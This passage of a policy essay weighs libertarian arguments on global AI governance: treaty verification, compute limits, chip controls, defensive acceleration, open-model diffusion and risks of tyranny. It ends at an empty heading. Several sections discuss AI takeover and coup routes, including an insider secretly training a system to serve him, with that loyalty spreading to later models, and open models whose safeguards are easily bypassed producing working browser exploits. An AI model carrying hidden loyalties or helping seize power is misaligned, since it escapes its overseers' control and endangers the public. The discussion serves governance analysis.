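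Nozick distinguishes acts that lead to harm only if the person later decides to do wrong from acts that risk harm without any further decision by that person. Buying chips and training researchers are more like the first kind. Starting a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system is more like the second, because any later decision to do harm would be the system's and not the developer's. The distinction therefore supports stopping a dangerous training run in another country, but it gives much less support to seizing that country's chips or forbidding its research, as treaty enforcement might require. However, outsiders may not learn of a training run until it is too late. Nozick accepts a similar disadvantage for rival protection agencies, saying that one may not stop another from growing merely because it will be harder to resist later. This is hard to accept when extinction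 is at stake, and he deliberately left open whether rights should give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror".

Nozick's 2.5 per cent was also the chance of a war, which most people would survive. If the war would kill 1 per cent of the neighbour's population, a 2.5 per cent chance of it has the same expected death toll as a 1-in-4,000 chance of killing them all. Nozick did not endorse this kind of conversion, but anyone who does could justify force against quite small risks of extinction. International law is stricter. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence if "an armed attack occurs", and a laboratory accident is not normally an armed attack.

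Even Nozick holds that a defender may use no more force than is necessary, and that the harm he does must be in some proportion to the threat. Force against a nuclear power would also endanger bystanders. Suppose a training run has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a missile strike on the data centre has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. Either would cause 40 million deaths in expectation, and the people endangered by the strike would not have consented to it. A libertarian who condemns the training run for gambling with other people's lives would have to condemn the strike too.

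Refusing to sell chips to the developer would be much less dangerous and would violate nobody's rights. But a voluntary boycott would fail if even one major supplier kept selling for profit, and a government that ordered its companies to join would be coercing people who had not endangered anyone themselves.

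## Whether agreements between sovereign states could be enough

Boycotts and lawsuits are unlikely to stop a determined developer in another country, so stopping dangerous AI projects will probably require governments, though not necessarily a world government. If a treaty among a few states would be enough to prevent catastrophe, a world state would be unnecessary, and much of the libertarian case against global authority could still be right even if the danger is real.

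### Why a few great powers might cooperate

In his essay for the Cato Institute, Somin argues that a handful of great powers can solve problems that are too big for one country. His reasoning, which he developed in a 2007 article with another law professor, John McGinnis, resembles Hume's point about two neighbours draining a meadow. In a group of four or five great powers, each is so large that the arrangement will probably collapse if it fails to do its share, so a government that tried to free ride would probably lose the benefits too. Somin gives the example of climate change. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, so an agreement among them could greatly reduce emissions even if every other country did nothing.

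The example gives his argument little support. Those five have negotiated about the climate for more than thirty years, and all of them joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, yet global carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2024. Somin could blame disagreement instead of free riding, since American governments have often doubted that deep cuts were worth their cost. He points out that disagreement would also hold back a world government, unless it was a dictatorship or a narrow oligarchy, and that this is good when the proposed action would do more harm than good. But a world legislature could act by majority vote, whereas an agreement among great powers needs the consent of each. Requiring every power's consent protects countries from bad policies, but it also lets one government block a good one.

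AI is a harder case for agreements between states than climate change. Climate harm depends on total emissions, so a deal that covers 80 per cent of them prevents most of the harm. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, a single developer outside the deal could cause a catastrophe.

Cheating on an AI agreement would also bring a larger reward. A country that secretly kept training more powerful systems would gain a lead over rivals that held back. Somin's reasoning works only if the rivals find out and respond. Suppose that each year of mutual restraint is worth 10 units more to a government than a year of racing, and that each year of undetected cheating is worth 15 more than a year of compliance. If rivals discover the cheating after one year and the race resumes, the government has gained 15 but loses 10 every year afterward, so it is worse off within two years.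 If discovery takes ten years, it has gained 150, and the losses take another fifteen years to cancel that gain. By then its lead might have become permanent. An agreement on AI therefore depends on how quickly its members can detect a breach.

### What the treaty record shows

States once came close to creating a world authority over a dangerous technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, proposed to the United Nations an international body that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with uranium mines. It would license and inspect the safer activities, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. In December the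 UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Either power could wreck the plan by refusing, and Somin expects states to cooperate in that situation. The main obstacle was distrust rather than free riding. The Soviet government feared that it would open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons, and the Americans feared that they would disarm while the Soviet Union built a bomb in secret.

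Two decades later the same governments backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required much less of them. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, while the other members agreed not to build any and accepted inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

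The treaty's inspectors missed a secret bomb programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s while they checked the nuclear material it had declared. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. Since 1997 governments have been able to sign an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. The inspectors did better in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 indicated that the government had made more plutonium than it admitted. But detection did not stop North Korea, which left the treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006.

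Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When its anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Negotiators then spent years drafting a system of inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose companies' secrets without reliably catching cheats.

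The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that states will sometimes accept intrusive checks. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, and have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, although no member has used this right. The worst failure was in Syria, which joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stocks. The treaty's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined.

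The Montreal Protocol has the best record. Its members first agreed to halve production of the main chemicals that destroy ozone, and later to phase them out. They also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and set up a fund to help poorer members pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. Scientists monitoring the air found that emissions of one of the chemicals had risen unexpectedly after 2012, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

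Favorable circumstances helped the Montreal Protocol a great deal. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals it restricted, and they were already developing substitutes. American officials had also calculated that deep cuts would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. Advanced AI also has few producers, but there is no obvious substitute for a superintelligence, and a government that expects one to bring military dominance would expect to give up that advantage by holding back. An AI agreement would be more likely to succeed if the great powers came to believe that they could not control such a system, because restraint would then be in each country's own interest.

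Thierer opposes a global AI regulator but accepts a role for some arms treaties. He thinks agreements modelled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons could help limit the trade in lethal autonomous weapons, and that treaties can influence behaviour even when nobody enforces them. But he expects many governments to refuse strict limits, just as more than thirty, including those of the United States, China and Russia, refused to join the 1997 treaty against landmines. He also mentions ten drums of uranium that international inspectors reported missing in Libya in 2023, and doubts that algorithms would be any easier to control. The Libyan case is less alarming than it sounds, because the uranium was natural and would need enrichment before use in a bomb, and local forces said within days that they had found the drums nearby. Training an advanced AI system also takes a large amount of physical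 equipment, housed in data centres that are much easier to keep track of than ten drums.

### How many people an agreement would have to watch

An agreement on asteroids would not require monitoring, because nobody would have to give up any activity. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, without needing any other country's cooperation.

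Biology would be among the hardest fields to monitor under a treaty. Only a few dozen laboratories in the world have the highest level of containment, but people can do dangerous work in thousands of ordinary ones, with equipment that also has legitimate uses. A treaty could concentrate on the smaller number of companies that make DNA to order, as Bostrom suggests, but this would become less effective as machines for making DNA at home improved.

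For now, advanced AI is closer to nuclear weapons. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) explain that chips are convenient to control because training an advanced system takes many of them, large collections are easy to detect, chips are easy to count, and only a few companies can supply them. Barnett and Scher work for the same institute that produced the draft treaty on superintelligence. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to halt dangerous AI development if they ever decide to. Barnett and Scher warn that controlling chips may become less useful, because better algorithms could let people train dangerous systems with fewer chips and more countries might learn to make them.

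### How fast the limit would have to fall

If governments banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, they would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, the limit after t years would have to be 10^26 / r^t to block the same systems.

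At present, reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 11,600 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed. The table shows how quickly that number could fall.

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Limit after 5 years | H100 chips to reach it in 100 days | Limit after 10 years | H100 chips to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 × 10^24 | 360 | 10^23 | 11 |
| Threefold | 4 × 10^23 | 48 | 2 × 10^21 | Less than 1 |
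| Sixfold | 10^22 | 2 | 2 × 10^18 | Less than 1 |

Developers rarely get even half of a chip's full speed, so they would need two or three times as many chips, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. Inspectors who start by visiting a few enormous buildings could, within five years, be looking for a rack of equipment that fits in an office.

It is uncertain which row applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at twofold to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates. One, covering 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a margin of error from about 1.8 to 6.3. Another used the falling price of running models instead of the cost of training them, and gave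 3.2, with a similarly wide range. Threefold therefore looks like a reasonable central guess, with sixfold near the upper end.

The rate could be even higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of around ten times a year. But it had few models to compare and describes the method as quite unreliable.

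Other evidence suggests that the table exaggerates how soon a small group could become dangerous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Earlier research had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times over a decade, but for a run of only 10^16 operations the gain might be 20 times, or about 1.35 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 72 per cent of the gain for large models came from a single change, replacing an older design with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Progress may therefore come in jumps that are hard to predict. But 10^16 operations is a million times less than 10^22, so people using the amounts of computation in the table might still benefit from most of the improvements.

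The past rates also come from a period when researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, so an agreement that took chips away might slow the discovery of better algorithms. Barnett and Scher treat this as an open question, since a shortage might instead lead researchers to find more efficient methods.

### Why an indefinite pause might need a world government

In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that governments could not delay advanced AI by more than a few decades without something like a global police state. (He is not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher.) He thinks countries would be tempted to break an agreement because, if AI can replace human labour, a country that did so might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though a country gains much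 less by being one. If some countries refused to join, the others might have to go to war to make the pause universal.

He then infers, from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, that about 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train an AI with human abilities. That much computation cost around $1 million when he wrote. By 2025, dozens of models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations without matching people at everything, so this would require algorithms that nobody has yet. But if someone found them, cheaper hardware would soon let many more people train such an AI. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, and at that rate $1 million would fall to about $60,000 in a decade.

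Matthew Barnett also thinks that researchers make most algorithmic progress through small experiments and by publishing ideas, so stopping it would require the police to suppress what most people regard as free speech. He quotes Bostrom's description of the freedom tag to show where this might lead, and fears that the habits of a police state would persist after the pause ended. He does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting this, and he admits that his conclusion is uncertain. *AI pause will likely backfire* accepts his argument and concludes that the machinery needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny too much.

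The threshold calculation supports the surveillance part of this argument. A powerful gaming card can perform about 10^14 operations a second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year. If the limit began at 10^26 operations and fell threefold a year, it would reach one card's yearly output in nine to ten years. At sixfold it would take about six years, and at twofold about fifteen. A single card lacks the memory to train a large model efficiently, which would add some time. But governments that kept lowering the limit would eventually have to monitor home computers or give up.

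The best reply to the fear that a pause on AI would lead to a police state is that states might well give up the pause first. One reader told Matthew Barnett that people and governments would almost certainly end it before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had enormous influence in the last century. This shows that such governments are possible, but not that rival states would submit to a common one to maintain a ban on AI. Letting the pause lapse would preserve liberty but leave the danger in place, so the reply will not reassure anyone who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone.

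### A pause with an end date

A short pause would be much easier to enforce. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 10^25 operations after two years, and reaching it in 100 days would still take nearly 1,300 chips at full speed. Inspectors could look for collections of that size without entering anyone's home.

Matthew Barnett is unsure whether a brief AI pause would be good or bad, but he doubts that it would stay brief. Biologists began a voluntary moratorium on combining DNA from different species in 1974 and soon ended it. But when Germany suspended some of its nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, a measure meant to last three months became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause could also last longer than planned, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. If developers had to prove this before the pause could end,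 it might last for decades.

A libertarian could reduce this risk by insisting that the pause expire unless every member votes to renew it. But Barnett and Scher, like the superintelligence treaty's drafters, think a halt might have to last for decades. They therefore cannot answer Matthew Barnett by proposing a short pause, although one could allow time to negotiate something else. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States might stop first and use its lead to negotiate with China, but this would fail if the lead were too small.

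Another reader of Matthew Barnett's essay favoured preparing the means to stop without deciding in advance to use them, because it might be too late to build a stop button once people agreed they needed one. This idea resembles both Barnett and Scher's Off Switch and Bostrom's turnkey totalitarianism, but a switch that affected only large data centres would be far less useful to a tyrant than one that turned on surveillance of the whole population.

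### Controls on chips

Governments could keep an agreement workable for longer if they controlled the supply of chips. Hardware progress depends on a few extremely expensive factories, whereas a new algorithm may need only a good idea. Matthew Barnett calculates that even if a ban multiplied the price of computing hardware by about ten, continued progress could cancel the effect within a decade. But a ban enforced at those factories might also stop much of that progress, leaving only better algorithms to keep lowering the cost of building AI.

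This would still be a large intervention in a market, and it would affect people who want chips for games, films or science. Barnett and Scher want governments to monitor as little computation as they safely can. They propose sorting uses of chips into categories, from those that need no monitoring to those that an agreement would forbid. They also want research on "breakout time", the time a country that broke the agreement would need to make its own chips or build a secret data centre. A long breakout time would let other countries respond before the violator gained much, which would make Somin's reasoning about small groups more plausible.

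States might try to restrain one another without any agreement by threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects, an approach Barnett and Scher call the "Threat of Sabotage". It needs no global body, but they rate its risk of war as high, and it remains stable only while each side can see and damage what the other is building. A verified agreement would also require each side to see what the other was doing, but neither would have to live under a constant threat of attack.

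### Verification that protects privacy

Inspectors can make some crude checks that reveal little about a data centre's work. A meter on the power supply can show whether a building is using far more electricity than its owner declared. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so groups joined only by slow links could still answer customers' questions but would be much less useful for training a powerful new model.

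A more precise method, proposed by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit in 2023, would have chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole model. Nobody can reconstruct the model from it, but even a slight change to the model would produce a completely different number. The developer would later show inspectors how the training had proceeded, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it on a trusted computer. If the results matched the fingerprints, the inspectors would know that the chips had done the declared work. They could check a sample of chips this way without taking away a copy of the finished model.

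In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium. It displayed only a red or green light, so that inspectors would learn nothing about the design of a warhead. The equipment worked in demonstrations, but the two governments never adopted it for routine inspections, which suggests that engineering is only part of the difficulty of verifying agreements.

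A libertarian has good reason to prefer these methods to inspectors who can read every file, but the methods also have weaknesses. Barnett and Scher warn that every country would want proof that the monitoring equipment contained no backdoor for a foreign intelligence service. A government could also use chips that can report their location or stop working on command to silence its critics. Developers might spread a training run over many small sites to avoid detection. Privacy-protecting verification works best on large data centres owned by companies. Once dangerous training could run on personal computers, the authorities would need a device in every home, even if it revealed only the type of calculation.

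### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a more decentralised approach, which he called "d/acc" in a 2023 essay. The name is short for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. Society would speed up technologies that make attacks fail, such as cleaner indoor air, fast vaccines and software with fewer security flaws, instead of watching everyone who might attack. People could adopt many of these without permission from a central authority, and they would be useful even if no catastrophe was coming. The proposal is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but it relies less on government and emphasises markets more.

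Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that relying on markets is a problem because much of safety is a public good, so companies will produce too little of it. He likes Buterin's efforts to find new ways of funding such goods, but says that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved the problem of making protection profitable. He suggests that a tax on dangerous AI might help. Such a tax would require government action, but a national tax would be a much smaller step than a world authority.

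Defence also has to be possible. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because some technologies, particularly biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Better defences could still prevent many attacks, and would reduce the number of dangers a treaty has to cover.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it. Vaccines and secure software would make it harder for such an AI to do serious damage if it were only moderately capable. Widely available AI can also strengthen defences, as Hugging Face showed when it used an AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. But a misaligned superintelligence could search for weaknesses that no human defender had thought of. If the defenders relied on equally advanced AI to find those weaknesses first, they would have to trust systems that might also be misaligned. Defensive acceleration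 can give people more time to learn how to control AI, but it doesn't solve that problem.

Buterin seems to accept this. In January 2025 he wrote that if liability rules proved too weak, he would favour the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. He wanted each approval to apply to every chip or none, which would make it harder to use the system against a particular country or company. Three international bodies would still decide whether anyone could use the most powerful computers.

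## Whether leaving AI without global rules protects liberty

Refusing to let international bodies control the world's most powerful computers protects liberty only if nobody else gains the same control. Somin and Caplan rely on competition between states to keep power dispersed, so that people under a bad government can leave it, or at least compare it with a better one. AI might end that competition even if states sign no treaty.

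### Routes to concentrated power

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, describe several ways this could happen in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade once AI can replace human researchers. The first country or company to reach this stage might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

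The most direct way would be military. If the leader in AI developed a defence that stopped nearly all missiles, it could attack, or threaten to, without fear of retaliation. Rivals who saw such a defence coming might strike before it was ready, so an unregulated race could also end in war. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on earth, which might let someone build such a force in secret. But the calculation covers only storage, and somebody would still have to manufacture billions of drones. A missile defence would also take years to build and test at present speeds.

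A leader could also use AI to seize power at home. Rulers and plotters have always depended on soldiers, who may refuse to obey. When hardliners tried to remove Gorbachev in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. An army of robots built to follow one person's orders would remove that obstacle. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, also worry that an insider at an AI company might secretly train a system to serve him. The loyalty could spread as that system helped to build later ones, including those that armies use.

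Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed. A military AI that dependably refused unlawful orders might protect a constitution better than human soldiers do. Davidson and his colleagues want governments and developers to adopt rules against AI-assisted coups, and they want audits for hidden loyalties. National law could require both, so the danger of a coup is not in itself an argument for a world authority. But it does show that a country could lose its freedom without one.

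AI could concentrate wealth as well. If machines did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of capital and land, and some countries could become far richer than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if the American economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would have ended up about the size of Germany's.

Libertarians do not object to unequal wealth that people acquire by trade, but they should worry about its effect on exit. Somin relies on governments competing for skilled workers. That competition would weaken if governments got their revenue from automated industry, because they would lose little when workers left, much as rulers with large oil revenues depend less on taxpayers. Other governments would also have less reason to admit those workers. Exit could therefore become less valuable even with two hundred countries to choose from.

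### How long a first mover could stay ahead

In Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan doubted that one country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the rest, because of modern communications. The history of the atomic bomb supports him. Caplan notes how quickly Stalin got the bomb by giving it priority over everything else in the Soviet economy, and the American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use those four years to conquer the world, although it had few bombs for most of that time and bombs alone cannot occupy a country.

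A useful test for AI is how far open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones, which stay on their developers' computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares them on an index that combines many tests, and has a separate index for cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cyber tests.

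| Comparison | Average or estimated lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ability, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure uses a lenient test for open models, because Epoch AI counts one as having caught up with an older closed model once the closed model is no longer better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also reports that the average gap was 8 points and that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which implies a lag of about seven months.

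The true lead may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies do not always release their best models. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, its lead would be three months longer than the figures suggest. The lag also varies with the task, so Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* against treating it as a single number. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer attacks against simulated networks.

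Since the leading open models are Chinese, these figures also roughly indicate the American lead over China. American companies are closer to one another. The best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April 2026 were within about four points of each other on Epoch's index, which is less than four months of progress at the recent rate. If progress continues at that rate, Caplan seems to be right, because nobody could conquer the world in a few months with a slightly better model.

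However, even a lead of a few months could be long if AI sped up its own development. At ten times the present pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate, which is longer than the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet nuclear test.

The leader's rivals would speed up too, so whether its relative lead widens depends on the form that growth takes. If two economies follow the same exponential curve six months apart, the follower's output stays a constant fraction of the leader's, but if the growth rate itself keeps rising, that fraction shrinks. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which the follower's economy at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead on the same curve. The leader's economy is then e^(2t+1) times as large, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2.

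Public figures so far show no sign of such a runaway. The best score on Epoch's index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, though equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in power. Physical work would also slow a leader down. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and software much more than research that needs slow or expensive experiments. On the other hand, ideas and stolen files now spread much faster than data centres do, so a rival that had copied the leader's model might still be unable to run it on the same scale. Caplan's claim is reasonable for AI as it has developed so far, but too confident about a period in which AI did most of the research.

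### What national governments already do with AI

A government can use AI against its own people without having a lead over other countries. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used a system that combines information from cameras, checkpoints and personal records. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' app and reported in 2019 that it flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity.

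Some evidence suggests that such technology works. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found that Chinese local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. Weather that usually brings protesters out then had less effect on protests in places that had bought more of the technology.

Surveillance with AI is common in democracies too. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that at least 75 of 176 countries used it, including about half of the advanced democracies. Freedom House, which monitors political rights, reported in 2023 that laws in at least 21 countries required or encouraged online platforms to use machine learning to remove speech the authorities disliked. Both counts are several years old, and neither measures how much freedom people lost, which depends on such things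 as whether a camera is used to find a stolen car or to identify everyone at a protest.

Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI surveillance could give authoritarian governments control over hundreds of millions of people. They class this as a recoverable catastrophe, unlike a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. But AI might also make national tyrannies harder to remove. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes softened because doubters rose to the top. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that future rulers could rely on AI systems whose loyalty never changes, and copy them exactly from one generation to the next. Such a regime might survive beside much freer neighbours.

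The global rules now under discussion would do little to stop governments from using AI to spy on their citizens. Training a facial-recognition system normally takes far less computation than the draft treaty on superintelligence would restrict, and the Council of Europe's treaty does not require members to apply it to national security. Libertarians can also reasonably doubt that governments that spy on their own citizens would write good international rules against spying, but the absence of such rules does not protect those citizens either.

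### The case for spreading AI widely

The libertarian remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI and to limit what governments may do with it. A person who has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer or a government wants to cut him off, and he can ask it questions without sending them to a company's computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year. Some people whose main concern is existential risk also want wider access. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

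Some laws already limit how governments use AI. The European Union's AI Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. A similar law could forbid an army to deploy weapons that would obey an unlawful order. Such laws depend on courts and legislatures to enforce them, so countries should adopt them before a government has an automated army.

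Open models alone are a weaker check on power than they first appear. An AI system's capacity depends partly on how many copies are running, so a citizen with one graphics card cannot counterbalance a ministry with 100,000 specialised chips, even if both use the same model. Only a few companies produce the leading open models, and they could stop publishing them. Lambert expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" with closed ones.

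### What diffusion costs

Diffusion also gives more people the capacity to do harm. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the updated version. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had used these fixes to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A company that runs a closed model can refuse to help with such an attack and close the attacker's account. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that nobody controls access to an open model and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. The same applies to biological knowledge, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

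For now, the most dangerous abilities are in closed models. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Supporters of openness reply that defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a gang that extorts hospitals can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both are probably right about the defenders they have in mind, since Hugging Face is a technology company with expert staff, unlike most organisations that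 attackers target.

The lag between open and closed models gives a leader time to exploit its advantage, but it also gives everyone else time to prepare before attackers get the same abilities. AISI's estimate of this lag for cyber abilities fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven. The shorter lag should reassure people who fear a monopoly, but it leaves hospitals less time to prepare for attacks.

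The risk also depends on how many people have a dangerous capability. Suppose each person or organisation with an AI able to design a deadly pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to kill. If a thousand have the AI, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.1 per cent a year. If a million have it, the chance is 63 per cent. Yet a thousand independent companies, universities and governments would be more than enough to prevent a monopoly. The case for opening models to everyone is therefore strong for those with ordinary abilities and weak for the few that could cause mass death. A libertarian can object that somebody would have to choose the thousand, and would probably favour governments and established companies.

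### What would show which effect is larger

Better data could narrow the disagreement. If developers disclosed how long they used their models before releasing them, outsiders could calculate the real lead. Outsiders could also track whether the gap in ability grew while the lag in months stayed the same, which would mean a lead was becoming more valuable. Military exercises could show whether a side with AI six months more advanced won slightly more often or almost every time.

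Investigators could measure the harm from open models by recording which model an attacker used and whether an older tool would have worked as well. Researchers could give some novices an open model and others only a search engine, then compare how well they performed harmless laboratory tasks that resemble making a pathogen. For software, the most informative test would compare how long attackers take to exploit a flaw with how long ordinary organisations take to install the repair. If open models shortened the time to repair more than the time to attack, openness would make people safer.

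The benefits to liberty are harder to measure, because researchers can count attacks but not the coups that a wide distribution of power prevented. They could at least study whether people under censorship used open models to get information their governments had blocked, and whether protests recovered where people used them this way. It would be best to collect some of this evidence before anyone publishes a model with dangerous new biological abilities, since a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

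## Weighing the risk of tyranny against the risk of catastrophe

Tyranny and catastrophe are both possible with or without a global authority. Deciding whether to create one requires estimating how likely each outcome is in either case, and how bad it would be. Most writers on both sides avoid giving numbers, but Caplan gives several, which readers can use to work out roughly how much an authority would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to justify its dangers.

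### Caplan's probabilities

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Caplan argues that people should put probabilities on the risks they discuss, because calling two risks "serious" doesn't show which is greater. He estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

| Assumption about the next thousand years | Caplan's probability |
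|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic tests for personality become cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to choose | 3% |
| The same tests exist, and governments regulate them extensively | 10% |

Together, the first three figures imply that Caplan puts the chance of a single world state at 20 per cent at most, since a 25 per cent risk of lasting tyranny under such a state would otherwise bring the total above 5 per cent. The chance must be lower still if some of the total risk comes from a world with fewer countries than today but more than one. His overall figure is therefore low mainly because he doubts that there will be a world state. He thinks lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely under a world state as in a world that keeps all its countries.

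In his essay for the Cato Institute, Somin guesses that if a world government came into being, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50 percent". This is less precise than Caplan's figure of 25 per cent, since it could mean either 25 per cent or 1 per cent.

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers tackling global problems, argues in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that the true risk is "much lower" than Caplan's overall estimate of 5 per cent, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan was estimating the chance of a regime that lasts a thousand years, not one that lasts forever, so the two estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

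A rough calculation in 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the risk below 1 per cent over about the next century. This is closer to Caplan's 5 per cent over a thousand years than it looks, since his figure works out to about 0.5 per cent a century if the risk is constant. The calculation gives a dictator who has the necessary technology and tries to entrench himself a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. That chance is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist him, but a dictator who had taken over a world government would face no outside resistance.

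### The break-even rule

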